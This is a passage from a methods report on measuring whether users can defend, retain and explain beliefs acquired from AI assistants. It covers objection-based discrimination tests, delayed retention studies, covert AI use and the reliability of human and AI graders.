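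Critics have also questioned whether there are two routes to persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that there is only one, in which people treat both an expert's word and an argument's content as evidence and can weigh either with more or less care. On that view, a user who has good reasons to trust the assistant and has thought about them is not being lazy. But the user may still be unable to answer an objection, because reasons to trust a source do not show how the conclusion depends on the facts.

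### Telling right challengers from wrong ones

Jones and colleagues came close to measuring a discrimination score. In each experiment, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. On the last of the five, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and participants were on average 90% sure of their original answer to that last question.

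| Advisor | Participants who switched when the advisor was right | Participants who switched when the advisor was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

Participants told right from wrong human advisors quite well. They did worse with GPT-5, where the gap between how often they switched to right and wrong answers could be due to chance. The difference between the human and GPT-5 gaps could also be due to chance. Reporting both switching rates is useful here too, because they show why GPT-5's gap was smaller. It was much better than a person at arguing people out of correct answers, but only somewhat better at correcting wrong ones.

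The gap disappeared when people knew little. On the last question of the first experiment, participants' average confidence was only 21%, and they switched 76% of the time when the AI was right and 82% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of the subject to detect a false claim. If so, users who hold a belief on trust should struggle to detect false counterarguments, even when they feel sure of the belief. Confidence usually comes with some knowledge, but an AI can raise confidence without adding knowledge, as when Marcoccia and colleagues' participants became much surer of their film answers while getting fewer right.

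In one conversation, a human advisor used mistaken reasoning to persuade the participant of the correct answer. The experiment counts this as a success because the participant ended up with the right answer, but it should lower a score for telling good arguments from bad ones. Testers therefore have to classify the argument as well as its conclusion.

People also judge better when they can compare two sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the same model argue for both a true and a false claim about unfamiliar technologies, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. A tester should therefore show objections one at a time, because seeing both sides can expose a mistake in one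 of them and make users look more discerning than they are alone.

Few experiments have challenged beliefs that people first acquired from an AI. Jones and colleagues challenged answers participants had reached by themselves, and *Just the Facts* challenged conspiracy theories participants already believed. Costello and colleagues came closest by using a second AI conversation to correct false claims from the first. But no participants received an unsound correction for comparison, so we can't tell whether they were more like Ada or Cleo.

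### Deciding which objections are sound

Persuasion researchers have often classified arguments as strong or weak by recording how a sample of people reacted to them. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, Hahn (2020) objects that this shows only which arguments those people found strong, not whether they were right to. The method would fail badly for the screening test, because most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists would have called the unsound objection sound.

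*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examined the "weak" arguments in published studies and found that some mentioned consequences irrelevant to the participants, while others mentioned undesirable consequences and so were arguments for the other side. Careful readers who reject an argument of the second kind may just be noticing a drawback, which weakens the evidence that careful thinkers can tell strong reasons from weak ones.

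Hahn instead judges an argument's strength by how much more likely its evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, "No side effects have turned up in trials" is worthless as an argument for a drug's safety if nobody has run any trials, because it would then be true of a dangerous drug too.

The screening example lets the tester calculate how far each objection should move someone. A positive result is ten times as common among ill people (90%) as among healthy people (9%), so it multiplies the odds of illness by ten:

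- In the original screening, the odds of illness before the test are 1 to 99. After a positive result they are 10 to 99, a 9% chance.
- In the group where half are ill, the odds before the test are 1 to 1. After a positive result they are 10 to 1, a 91% chance.

A user who accepts the sound objection should therefore go from 91% to 9% sure that the result is false, a fall of about 82 points. The unsound objection should cause no fall, because its 90% is already part of the factor of ten. A perfect score is about 82, so Ada's 55 is about 27 points short.

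Ada may also have doubted that half the group was ill. Hahn points out that probability theory, like logic, cannot establish whether an argument's premises are true. The tester can remove this ambiguity by telling users to assume that the facts in an objection are correct but to decide for themselves what follows. The false statement in the unsound objection is an inference ("which means a 90% chance that she is ill"), so this instruction does not require users to accept it.

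For most beliefs, no exact calculation can show whether an objection is sound, so at least two experts should classify each objection independently and discard any on which they disagree. Testers can also try the objections on ordinary people who have never heard the explanation, to check that the sound and unsound ones seem equally convincing. If everyone finds an unsound objection silly, resisting it doesn't show that a user can defend the belief. These checks should use people, not AI models, because *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found signs that tests in which one AI persuades another overestimate how easily AI persuades humans.

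### Moral and political beliefs

On contested questions, experts may agree about an objection's facts and logic but not about how much it should matter. Suppose an assistant has convinced a user that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre because a similar charge elsewhere reduced traffic. People on either side of the debate could accept that "Traffic there had been falling at the same rate for years before the charge" is a sound objection to that reason, if it is true, and that "The mayor who introduced the charge was unpopular" is not.

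However, a user can see the force of the objection "The charge is unfair to poorer drivers" and still reasonably think that cleaner air matters more, so it would not be a failing if their confidence barely fell. The tester should therefore attack the reason the user gave, ask how sure the user is of that reason, and score only objections that supporters and opponents of the policy classify the same way. Users' confidence in the policy itself is worth recording, but there is no correct amount for it to fall.

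Inoculation research may also apply less well to openly controversial beliefs. McGuire expected people who hold such beliefs to behave differently from his students, because they know that others disagree and are more motivated to collect arguments for their own side. A user with a long-held political opinion may come to the test with replies ready, most of them learned before the conversation with the AI.

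*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) offers a respectful way to challenge moral judgements. The researchers had ChatGPT prepare counterarguments to both possible answers to each moral dilemma, so every participant could receive one. They also told participants that the AI had not judged their answer to be wrong, which makes people less likely to change their minds just because they think they have failed. The same instruction would suit political beliefs.

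### Choosing who delivers the challenge

An AI challenger is more persuasive than a human one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, compared with 7.3 points for human persuaders. Scores from tests with different challengers are therefore not comparable. An AI that argues freely can also invent evidence for an unsound counterargument and make a simple mistake convincing.

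People have the opposite problem, because they argue badly for claims they do not believe. In the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, human advisors arguing for a false answer persuaded 43% of participants when the advisors had originally chosen that answer themselves, but only 26% when they had not. A tester who knows that an objection is unsound may well give this away. Fixed written objections avoid both problems. They can't be adapted to a user's reply, but they are the only practical way to match the sound and unsound objections exactly in length, tone and confidence.

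The assistant that supplied the belief should not also appear to be the challenger, because its track record affects how people respond. Jones and colleagues' third experiment included participants who learned after each conversation whether the AI had been right. They gave up a confidently held correct answer 67% of the time if the AI had been right four times before, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong four times. The simplest way to introduce an objection is "Another person might say", which doesn't attribute the objection to an authority.

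### Separating argument from social pressure

Cleo's confidence may fall because she finds both objections convincing or because she dislikes disagreeing. The discrimination score doesn't show which, because it removes whatever the two falls have in common. The tester can add a challenge that contains no argument, such as "I don't think that's right. Her positive result is probably true." If Cleo's confidence falls by 55 points after this too, she is yielding to pressure. If it falls by 5, she responds to arguments but can't tell good ones from bad.

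The third experiment of Jones and colleagues included a challenge of this kind. On the last question, participants were on average 95% sure of a correct answer, and the AI argued for the wrong one. Conversations made 42% of participants switch, and a message stating only that the other answer was correct made 17% of its recipients switch. About 3% would have switched by chance. On earlier questions, participants without feedback accepted these bare messages about as often when they were false (32%) as when they were true (25%), because the messages gave them no argument to examine.

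Flattery and other participants' reactions can also put pressure on users, though less obviously. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across the experiments of Jones and colleagues, so an objection should not open by praising the user. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people discussed eating habits alongside another AI agent. When the discussion began with an icebreaker, people changed their attitudes more if that agent appeared to be persuaded than if it resisted. Testers should therefore not show users how other people responded, and users should enter their ratings privately rather than announce them to the challenger.

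### Consent and debriefing

An unsound counterargument is misinformation, and some users will believe it. The fairest precaution is to tell everyone beforehand that some objections will be good and others bad, which also removes the need for deception. But the warning will make users more careful than usual, so the score will measure how well they can evaluate objections rather than how well they normally do. Testers who want to measure normal behaviour can follow Jones and colleagues, who said on the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would explain it fully at the end.

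McGuire told students why he had deceived them and warned them not to believe anything just because it had appeared in one of the messages. Jones and colleagues gave participants a list of every question they had answered, with the correct answers. In the debriefing for the screening test, the tester should tell the user which objection was unsound, explain the mistake, and then ask again what the user believes. Otherwise a user like Cleo, who came in with a correct belief, may leave without it.

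With a real patient, the tester should keep to an invented case and never argue against the patient's own diagnosis. The patient may still apply the unsound objection to their own result, so the tester should correct the false statement immediately and say briefly that the assistant's answer was right for the original screening. The full explanation should come after the last test, because it would teach the patient the reasons and spoil any delayed test of them.

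## Testing again after the assistant is gone

A user who explains the screening result perfectly just after the chat may remember only "probably false" a month later. Another may remember the count of 1,000 people but think it came from a biology lesson. Users can forget the belief, the reasons for it or where it came from while remembering the others, so a delayed test has to measure each separately.

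### Keeping the belief and losing the reasons

Retention is what remains of the belief, and separately of its reasons, after a stated delay. A user who understood the screening result at first can end up in any of four positions:

| | Reasons kept | Reasons lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief kept** | Still thinks the result is probably false and can explain why | Still thinks the result is probably false but can't explain why |
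| **Belief lost** | Remembers the argument but no longer accepts the conclusion | Has gone back to thinking that a positive result probably means illness |

The main concern is the user who keeps the belief but forgets the reasons for it. If this user develops symptoms, they will remember nothing that would give them cause to doubt the assistant's answer. A follow-up survey that measures only confidence will count this user as a lasting success. Dropping the belief while remembering the reasons can be sensible, for example if the user has since learned that half the people in their group have the disease.

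A delayed test alone cannot distinguish users who have forgotten the reasons for a belief from users who never knew them. Suppose 100 users leave the chat believing that the result is probably false, and 60 of them can explain why. A month later, 85 still believe it, but only 25 can explain why, all of them from the original 60. Retention of the belief is 85%, while retention of the reasons is 25/60, or about 42%. Only a test on the first day can show which of the other 60 who still believe it could once explain why.

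People who understand something still forget details. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports that 85% of students who had written short programs without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, and 65% could two days later. Those who forgot a line may still have understood the program. Similarly, a user who can't remember whether the false-positive rate was 9% or 7% can rebuild the argument with either figure. The delayed test should therefore supply the figures again.

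### Remembering where the belief came from

Psychologists distinguish between item memory, knowing that you have met something before, and source memory, knowing where, when and how you met it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember whether they created something with or without AI. Earlier research helps explain this. People who brainstorm together sometimes claim someone else's idea without realising it, and they can mistake the ease of reading something for a sign that they wrote it. Chatbots write fluently, so users may be especially likely to mistake an assistant's arguments for their own.

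People can understand something without remembering where they learned it, just as most people can do long division without remembering who taught them. But forgetting the source matters when it turns out to be unreliable. If the assistant was promoting a treatment, a user who remembers getting the 9% figure from it can check the figure, while a user who thinks it came from school has no reason to. Poor source memory also makes a justification test harder to interpret, because users asked which parts they took from the assistant may sincerely give the wrong answer.

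A tester can measure source memory by showing users a list of statements. Some come from what the assistant said in the chat, some from what the user wrote before the chat, and some from neither. For each statement, the user chooses "the assistant", "me", "somewhere else" or "I don't remember", and the tester checks the answers against the transcript. This task has to come last because the statements reveal the reasons users have to recall in the other tasks.

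### How long the beliefs last

Most evidence on retention covers belief alone, because most follow-ups only ask people to rate their belief again. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds with people who believed a conspiracy theory, using evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%. Participants in the first of the two main studies rated the theory again ten days and two months later, and their belief had not detectably recovered. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, it changed by an estimated 0.03 points out of 100, with a margin of about 2 points either way.

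In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The researchers say their findings hold after a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, contains 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that remained after two months. The main result therefore seems sound, but the more detailed figures above come from the original version and may have changed slightly.

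Effects on political opinions faded much faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after people talked to GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, for which participants were contacted again in September 2026. In its three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 people rated their views again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

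The political effects lost more than half their size in one month, while the conspiracy effect showed no loss in two, so time alone doesn't explain why these results differ. The subject may matter more. The conspiracy believers discussed a factual claim they had chosen themselves, and the AI answered their own evidence for it. The political participants discussed a policy the researchers had chosen, and they could keep hearing arguments about it from news and friends for months. None of these studies tested this explanation.

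The 2026 follow-up also let the researchers check whether the AI had persuaded people without making them think. The AI's long, rapid messages might have left people little time to evaluate its claims, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner. But the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. This is only weak evidence that people had thought carefully, because so little of either effect remained to compare.

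A study of educational myths compared an AI with ordinary reading material. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Each person either discussed their strongest myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage correcting it, or chatted with the AI about something unrelated. These are the average ratings, out of 100, of people who completed every survey:

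| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The AI group was about 10 points ahead of the textbook group straight after the session and about 9 points ahead two months later. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the later difference was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 17 points in the AI group's favour to 1 point in the textbook group's. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the groups converged by two months because the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the average gap barely changed, and the interval is too wide to show whether the AI group kept most of its lead or lost all of it.

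The AI's lead over the unrelated chat shrank from 33 points to 18. About two-thirds of the drop came from belief continuing to fall in the unrelated-chat group. Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's highest-rated myth, so ratings were likely to fall somewhat anyway. Some people may also have looked the myth up after answering questions about it. An effect can therefore shrink even if the people who talked to the AI forget very little, so a tester has to follow the comparison group for just as long.

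### What happens to knowledge and effort

Evidence on what people can remember and do without AI comes mainly from programming, mathematics and reading. Bergh and Vassar gave students 30 minutes to solve three problems in the programming language C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. They analysed results from 55 students. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on their code, compared with 69% for the Google group. All the students then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT scored the answers.

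| Group | Quiz score straight after | Quiz score 48 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Search without AI | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The gap was already there when the students finished and hardly changed over the next two days, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have learned less at the start rather than forgotten it faster. They spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 minutes for the others, so the gap may be partly because they needed to spend less time thinking about the code.

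A small difference in forgetting could have gone undetected in a group this size. Answering the questions once may also have helped both groups remember the material, and students knew a follow-up was coming. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment with beginners learning Python in which AI assistance did not significantly affect retention, either immediately or a week later.

People may also try less hard once the AI is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. About half, chosen at random, worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave them three more problems. The rest did all the problems without AI. Everyone could skip problems, and wrong answers had no penalty, so skipping was a sign that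 someone didn't want to try.

| Experiment | Solved without AI: earlier AI access vs none | Skipped: earlier AI access vs none |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% vs 74% | 20% vs 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% vs 77% | 10% vs 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% vs 89% | 8% vs 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that threshold if they had GPT-5. The second experiment fixed this by using a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solve rates shrank to 6 points, and the gap in skip rates could have been due to chance.

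In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI access said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain the gap.

These tests took place within minutes, so they don't show whether the effects last. They do suggest that a blank answer in a delayed test of a belief may mean either that the user forgot the reasons or that they didn't bother to write them down. Testers should therefore record skipped questions separately from wrong ones.

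### Trattner's two quantities

When accuracy falls after an AI disappears, it is tempting to conclude that using the AI made people worse. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two measures that help avoid this mistake. They concern people who check whether claims are true. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) measures how earlier practice with an AI changes what people can do later without it:

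ETE = delayed accuracy without AI after practising with AI − delayed accuracy without AI after a comparison activity

The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) measures how much the AI adds at the moment, among people who have had the same practice:

TRC = current accuracy with AI − current accuracy without AI

The same definitions in symbols are:

ETE(c, k) = E[Y_delay(c) − Y_delay(k)]

TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, AI on) − Y_now(c, AI off)]

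Here c is practice with the AI and k is the comparison activity. Y is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over people and claims. For the ETE, the tester randomly assigns people to c or k, then gives both groups new claims after the same delay and with the same resources. For the TRC, the tester randomly decides when the AI is available.

Trattner illustrates the measures with invented figures, in which the TRC is 20 points and people score as follows after a delay:

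| Earlier activity | Accuracy after a delay, without AI |
|---|---|
| Practice with AI | 70% |
| Practice without AI | 70% |
| No additional practice | 60% |

People are 20 points more accurate while they have the AI, but later they do no better than people who practised without it, so the ETE relative to that group is 70 − 70 = 0 points. Trattner describes the AI as providing "verification on loan" relative to practice without it. People who practised with the AI did learn something, because their ETE relative to people who had no additional practice is 70 − 60 = 10 points.

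The TRC of 20 points does not show that anyone lost a skill. If people score 90% with the AI and 70% without it, a chart would show a steep drop on the day the AI disappeared, even if they could never do better than 60% before they started practising and had therefore improved. Someone who gets 60% of multiplications right in their head and all of them right with a calculator has a TRC of 40 points on the first day, before any skill could have faded. If a better AI raised assisted accuracy from 90% to 100%, the TRC would rise from 20 to 30 points although people's own ability had not changed. Trattner therefore recommends reporting both accuracies beside the difference.

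To show that people have lost a skill, a tester needs comparable tests from before and after they used the AI, and a group that did not use it in between. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped when GPT-5 was removed, but that alone is not evidence of harm. People who had used GPT-5 also did worse on the final problems than the comparison group, which is better evidence, though the comparison group may have improved more through practice.

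Trattner's own data show how easily a test can fail to measure the TRC. In a study of health claims, people who saw the AI's answer first were right 88.6% of the time with the AI and 69.2% without it. But the four questions with the AI always came before the four without it, so tiredness or practice could have affected the 19.4-point difference. Mixing the two kinds of question at random would have prevented this.

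A tester can apply the ETE to a single belief. In the screening example, some users would talk to the assistant and others would read the clinic's leaflet. A week later, both groups would solve the problem about parasites in dogs without help. If their pass rates don't differ significantly, that alone doesn't show that the assistant and the leaflet work equally well. Trattner advises deciding beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, such as 5 points. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% one, lies between −5 and +5 points.

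### Choosing the delay

Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, and longer follow-ups if people will use the AI repeatedly at work or in their studies. For beliefs, a second follow-up after at least two months is worthwhile. In Corbett and Tangen's AI group, belief in the myth looked stable after ten days but had risen by about 7 points at two months. It took even longer to see how little of the political effects would remain.

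Like a pretest, an explanation test on the first day can affect later answers, so only a random half of the users should take it. Each test should use new problems, and the tester should rotate the sets so that some users get on the first day the problems that others get two months later. Otherwise, a harder set at two months would look like forgetting.

Users may learn more during the delay, or ask the assistant the same question again. At the end of the last test, the tester can ask whether they have read or talked about the subject in the meantime. A deadline also helps, because someone who answers a ten-day survey after six weeks has had much longer to forget.

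### Deciding what users may consult

An unassisted test is one taken without the AI system or an equivalent one, but this leaves open whether users may search the web or look at their notes. Trattner points out that tests with and without such resources measure different abilities. For the screening result, a tester could use two versions:

| Version | Users may consult | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
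| Closed | Paper, a calculator, and the prevalence and error rates printed in the question | Whether they can still produce and use the reasons |
| Open | The same, plus ordinary web pages | Whether they can find the reasons again and check them |

The closed version should come first. A user who fails it but passes the open version has forgotten the reasons but can recover them. That may be enough for a patient who has time to read before an appointment.

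The original chat should stay hidden in both versions. The open version also needs a search engine that does not generate answers, and the tester should block the major AI sites, as Bergh and Vassar did.

### Detecting covert AI use

Hidden AI use can reverse the result of a retention test. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematics placement test that many American colleges use. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems solved by moving parts of a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to the graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised tests.

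If half the students used to get a question right, these changes would mean about 43% getting it right under supervision and 65% without it. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought students were remembering more. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use directly, and different students took the two kinds of test, but few other explanations would fit both a fall in supervised scores and a rise in unsupervised ones.

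Asking people whether they used AI is not enough. In an earlier study that Rismanchian and colleagues cite, more than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Disabling copy and paste, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did in their second study, prevents the easiest form of cheating, but people can still use AI on a phone. Problems that require moving parts of a graph are becoming less secure as AI systems learn to read images and control browsers.

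Supervising the test is the most reliable way to ensure that users answer without help. If supervising everyone costs too much, the tester can supervise a random sample and compare their scores with everyone else's. Much higher scores among the unsupervised users would suggest that they had help, although some people perform worse when watched.

### Handling dropout

People who skip a delayed test may differ from those who take it. Users who found the explanation confusing may be less willing to come back and write about it, in which case the remaining users would score higher than the whole group would have. Dropout rates can also differ between groups. In Corbett and Tangen's study, 20% of the unrelated-chat group had dropped out by two months, compared with 11% of the AI dialogue group and 8% of the textbook group.

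Costello, Pennycook and Rand made the same cautious assumption as Boissin and colleagues, that the 14% of participants who did not return had gone back to their original belief. In their original analysis, the effect after two months was still 12.7 points. For a test of reasons, the corresponding assumption is that everyone who does not return would have failed.

A tester can also work out the best and worst cases. Suppose the tester assigns 100 people to the assistant and 100 to a leaflet. Eighty assistant users return and 60 of them pass, while 90 leaflet readers return and 54 pass. Among those who return, 75% of assistant users and 60% of leaflet readers pass, so the assistant seems 15 points better.

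If none of the missing assistant users and all of the missing leaflet readers would have passed, the pass rates become 60% for the assistant and 64% for the leaflet, which puts the leaflet 4 points ahead. In the opposite case, the rates are 80% for the assistant and 54% for the leaflet, which puts the assistant 26 points ahead. Both extremes are unlikely, but the conclusion depends heavily on people nobody tested. Similar return rates would not remove the problem, because different kinds of people might have left each group.

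The cheapest way to deal with dropout is to reduce it, by paying more for the last session than for the first and sending reminders. The tester should also recruit extra people at the start. If 200 people must finish and 80% usually return, the tester needs to recruit 250.

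## How reliable the test scores are

Suppose a user scores 3 out of 5 at the follow-up for explaining the screening result. Another marker might have given the same answer a 4, and the user might have scored higher on a different question or when less tired. Reliability, or consistency, is how little a score would change with a different marker, question or day. Validity is how far the score reflects understanding rather than fluency, schooling, nerves or what the user knew before the chat.

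A score can be consistent without being valid. A marker who gives full marks to any answer containing "base rate" will give the same marks next week, but they will include full marks for the user who mistakenly thought the medical test was less accurate for rare diseases.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two markers can agree often without reading anything. If each passes 90% of answers at random, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Agreement beyond chance is the share of the remaining 18 points that they achieve. Two markers who pass 90% of answers and agree on 91% of them therefore score only 0.5:

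(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Cohen's kappa measures how well two markers agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works for more than two markers and can count near misses as partial agreement. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

Test-retest reliability is how closely scores from one occasion match scores from another. Researchers often report it as a correlation, which is high if the same people score highest both times. The intraclass correlation is stricter because it also falls if everyone's scores go up or down.

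### How well people agree

Human marks are a weaker standard for judging AI markers than they might seem. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, gave 28 graders the same marking scheme and 40 programs by beginners. Agreement between graders, measured by alpha, averaged 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. One program appeared twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same marks on all four criteria both times.

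Messer and colleagues also describe a study that is closer to marking explanations of beliefs than marking programs is. Thirty assessors marked answers to a calculus exam, including two in which correctness and good reasoning conflicted. Twelve assessors gave one of these answers the higher mark, 13 gave it to the other, and five marked them equally. A tester therefore has to decide in advance how much credit to give a right conclusion without its reasons. A review that Messer and colleagues cite found that marking schemes can improve consistency if they are specific to the topic, score each part separately and come with examples or training.

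### AI examiners at two American universities

In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) replaced a final exam at New York University with a spoken conversation with an AI. The AI asked students about their own project and a case from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each scored the transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Each model then received the other two's scores and reasons and could revise its own scores.

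| | Autumn 2025 (36 students) | Spring 2026 (37 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| All three scores identical, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Alpha before discussion | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha after discussion | 0.86 | 0.90 |

In another 60% of the autumn ratings, the models were one point apart before the discussion. The published paper gives 29% as the figure before discussion, although The Decoder reported both the 29% and the 60% as results after it.

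Agreement after discussion is a poor measure of consistency, because a model that has seen two other scores is no longer an independent marker. The models cited the transcript when they changed their scores, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos can't rule out that they were partly moving towards each other's numbers. A tester can use the scores given after discussion as final marks but should report the agreement before discussion as the reliability. Even the earlier agreement may overstate reliability, since *CALLIOPE* (2026) points out that AI graders can share training biases and so make the same mistakes.

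The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's marks were close to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after seeing the evidence behind them. This check was informal, and the instructor's final opinion was not independent of the AI's.

The examiner can be inconsistent too. In autumn, 31% of the turns in which it asked a question contained more than one, and it rephrased questions when students asked it to repeat them. It was supposed to choose randomly from eight cases, but it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. The researchers later had ordinary code pick the case. In a test of beliefs, fixing the wording of the main questions would remove most of these differences between users.

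In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) used two AI agents to give a typed exam at the University of Illinois. An interviewer questioned the student without access to the answers. A hidden evaluator compared each reply with the marking scheme and told the interviewer whether to ask more or move on. Students were supposed to get full credit only for points they raised without leading questions.

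Eleven students made 41 attempts, 40 of which received a grade on a four-level scale. When a different model regraded the transcripts, it gave the same grade in 35% of cases and came within one level in 80%. The original evaluator gave the top grade to 20 attempts, and the second model gave it to only two.

The cause was mainly the method of grading, not the choice of model. When the original model graded the finished transcripts, its grades matched the second model's 65% of the time, but they matched the live grades, given during the conversation, only about a third of the time. The live evaluator seems to have given credit for points that the interviewer had drawn out. The researchers later simulated a student who knew everything but volunteered nothing, and the live system wrongly gave it the top grade. A tester should therefore have the whole transcript graded afterwards, including the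 follow-up questions.

Challen and Zilles also graded ten transcripts themselves, deliberately including more disputed cases than usual. Their grades matched on six and were within one level on nine. They disagreed partly about whether to average the parts of the exam or go by the weakest, and applying the same rule to both sets of grades halved the disagreement. Better models would not solve this kind of problem, because someone still has to choose the rule.

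### Marking the same answer and testing the same person

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had an AI agent mark 15 handwritten computer graphics exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.96. Total marks differed by 0.78 out of 20 on average, and no student crossed a grade boundary. But the AI was more lenient than AlGhamdi both times, giving marks that averaged more than a point higher.

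On another 20 exams, agreement beyond chance between the AI and AlGhamdi was 0.98 for multiple-choice questions and 0.65 for questions that asked students to judge between competing explanations. These figures are somewhat inflated, because AlGhamdi corrected some of the AI's marks and some of their own after comparing them. Agreement was only 0.26 and 0.15 on two questions about a friend's misleading advice. The AI tended to give marks for defining technical terms correctly, even when the student had not used the terms to answer the friend. A marker like this might well pass the user who writes "base rate" without being able to explain it.

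Marking a paper twice also doesn't show whether the student would do equally well on another paper. When Sarne and colleagues had their AI regrade the same transcripts, the reliability was 0.98, but scores from two examinations of the same student correlated at only 0.31. The examinations covered different programs, so some of the difference in scores was probably real. Still, the correlation was similar, 0.34, between two five-minute oral exams that human staff gave on another course. A tester with limited money would probably gain more from adding a second question than from hiring a second marker.

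### Filling in a missing step

Markers agree much more about what a person wrote than about what the person left out. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), annotators agreed on the stated premises in essays with a kappa of 0.83. In *Annotating Implicit Reasoning in Arguments with Causal Links* (2021), three experts judged proposed reconstructions of unstated reasoning. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.46 on whether one step followed from another and 0.44 on how good the reconstruction was. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes an earlier study in which annotators wrote missing premises in their own words, and only 32% of the words overlapped. The overlap understates their agreement, because two people can word the same premise differently.

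Two markers might interpret the answer "It's probably false because the disease is rare" differently. One might supply the missing step that healthy people therefore produce most of the positive test results, while another might suspect the user means that laboratories have little practice with rare diseases. Cacean argues in *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures* that many texts allow several reconstructions and that no improvement in the coding scheme can change this.

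Cacean proposes treating the people who code a text as a random sample of all the trained people who could have coded it. Researchers can then calculate whether two texts differ by more than the coders disagree. A tester could similarly have several markers read the explanations from two groups of users. But if an explanation is missing a step and the tester can still reach the user, it is easier to ask what the step is. Without an answer, markers should score only the steps on the page.

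### How many questions to ask

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability improves when a test has more questions. If one question has reliability r, a test with k similar questions has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

One question with reliability 0.4 therefore becomes a four-question test with reliability of about 0.73:

(4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 1.6 / 2.2 ≈ 0.73

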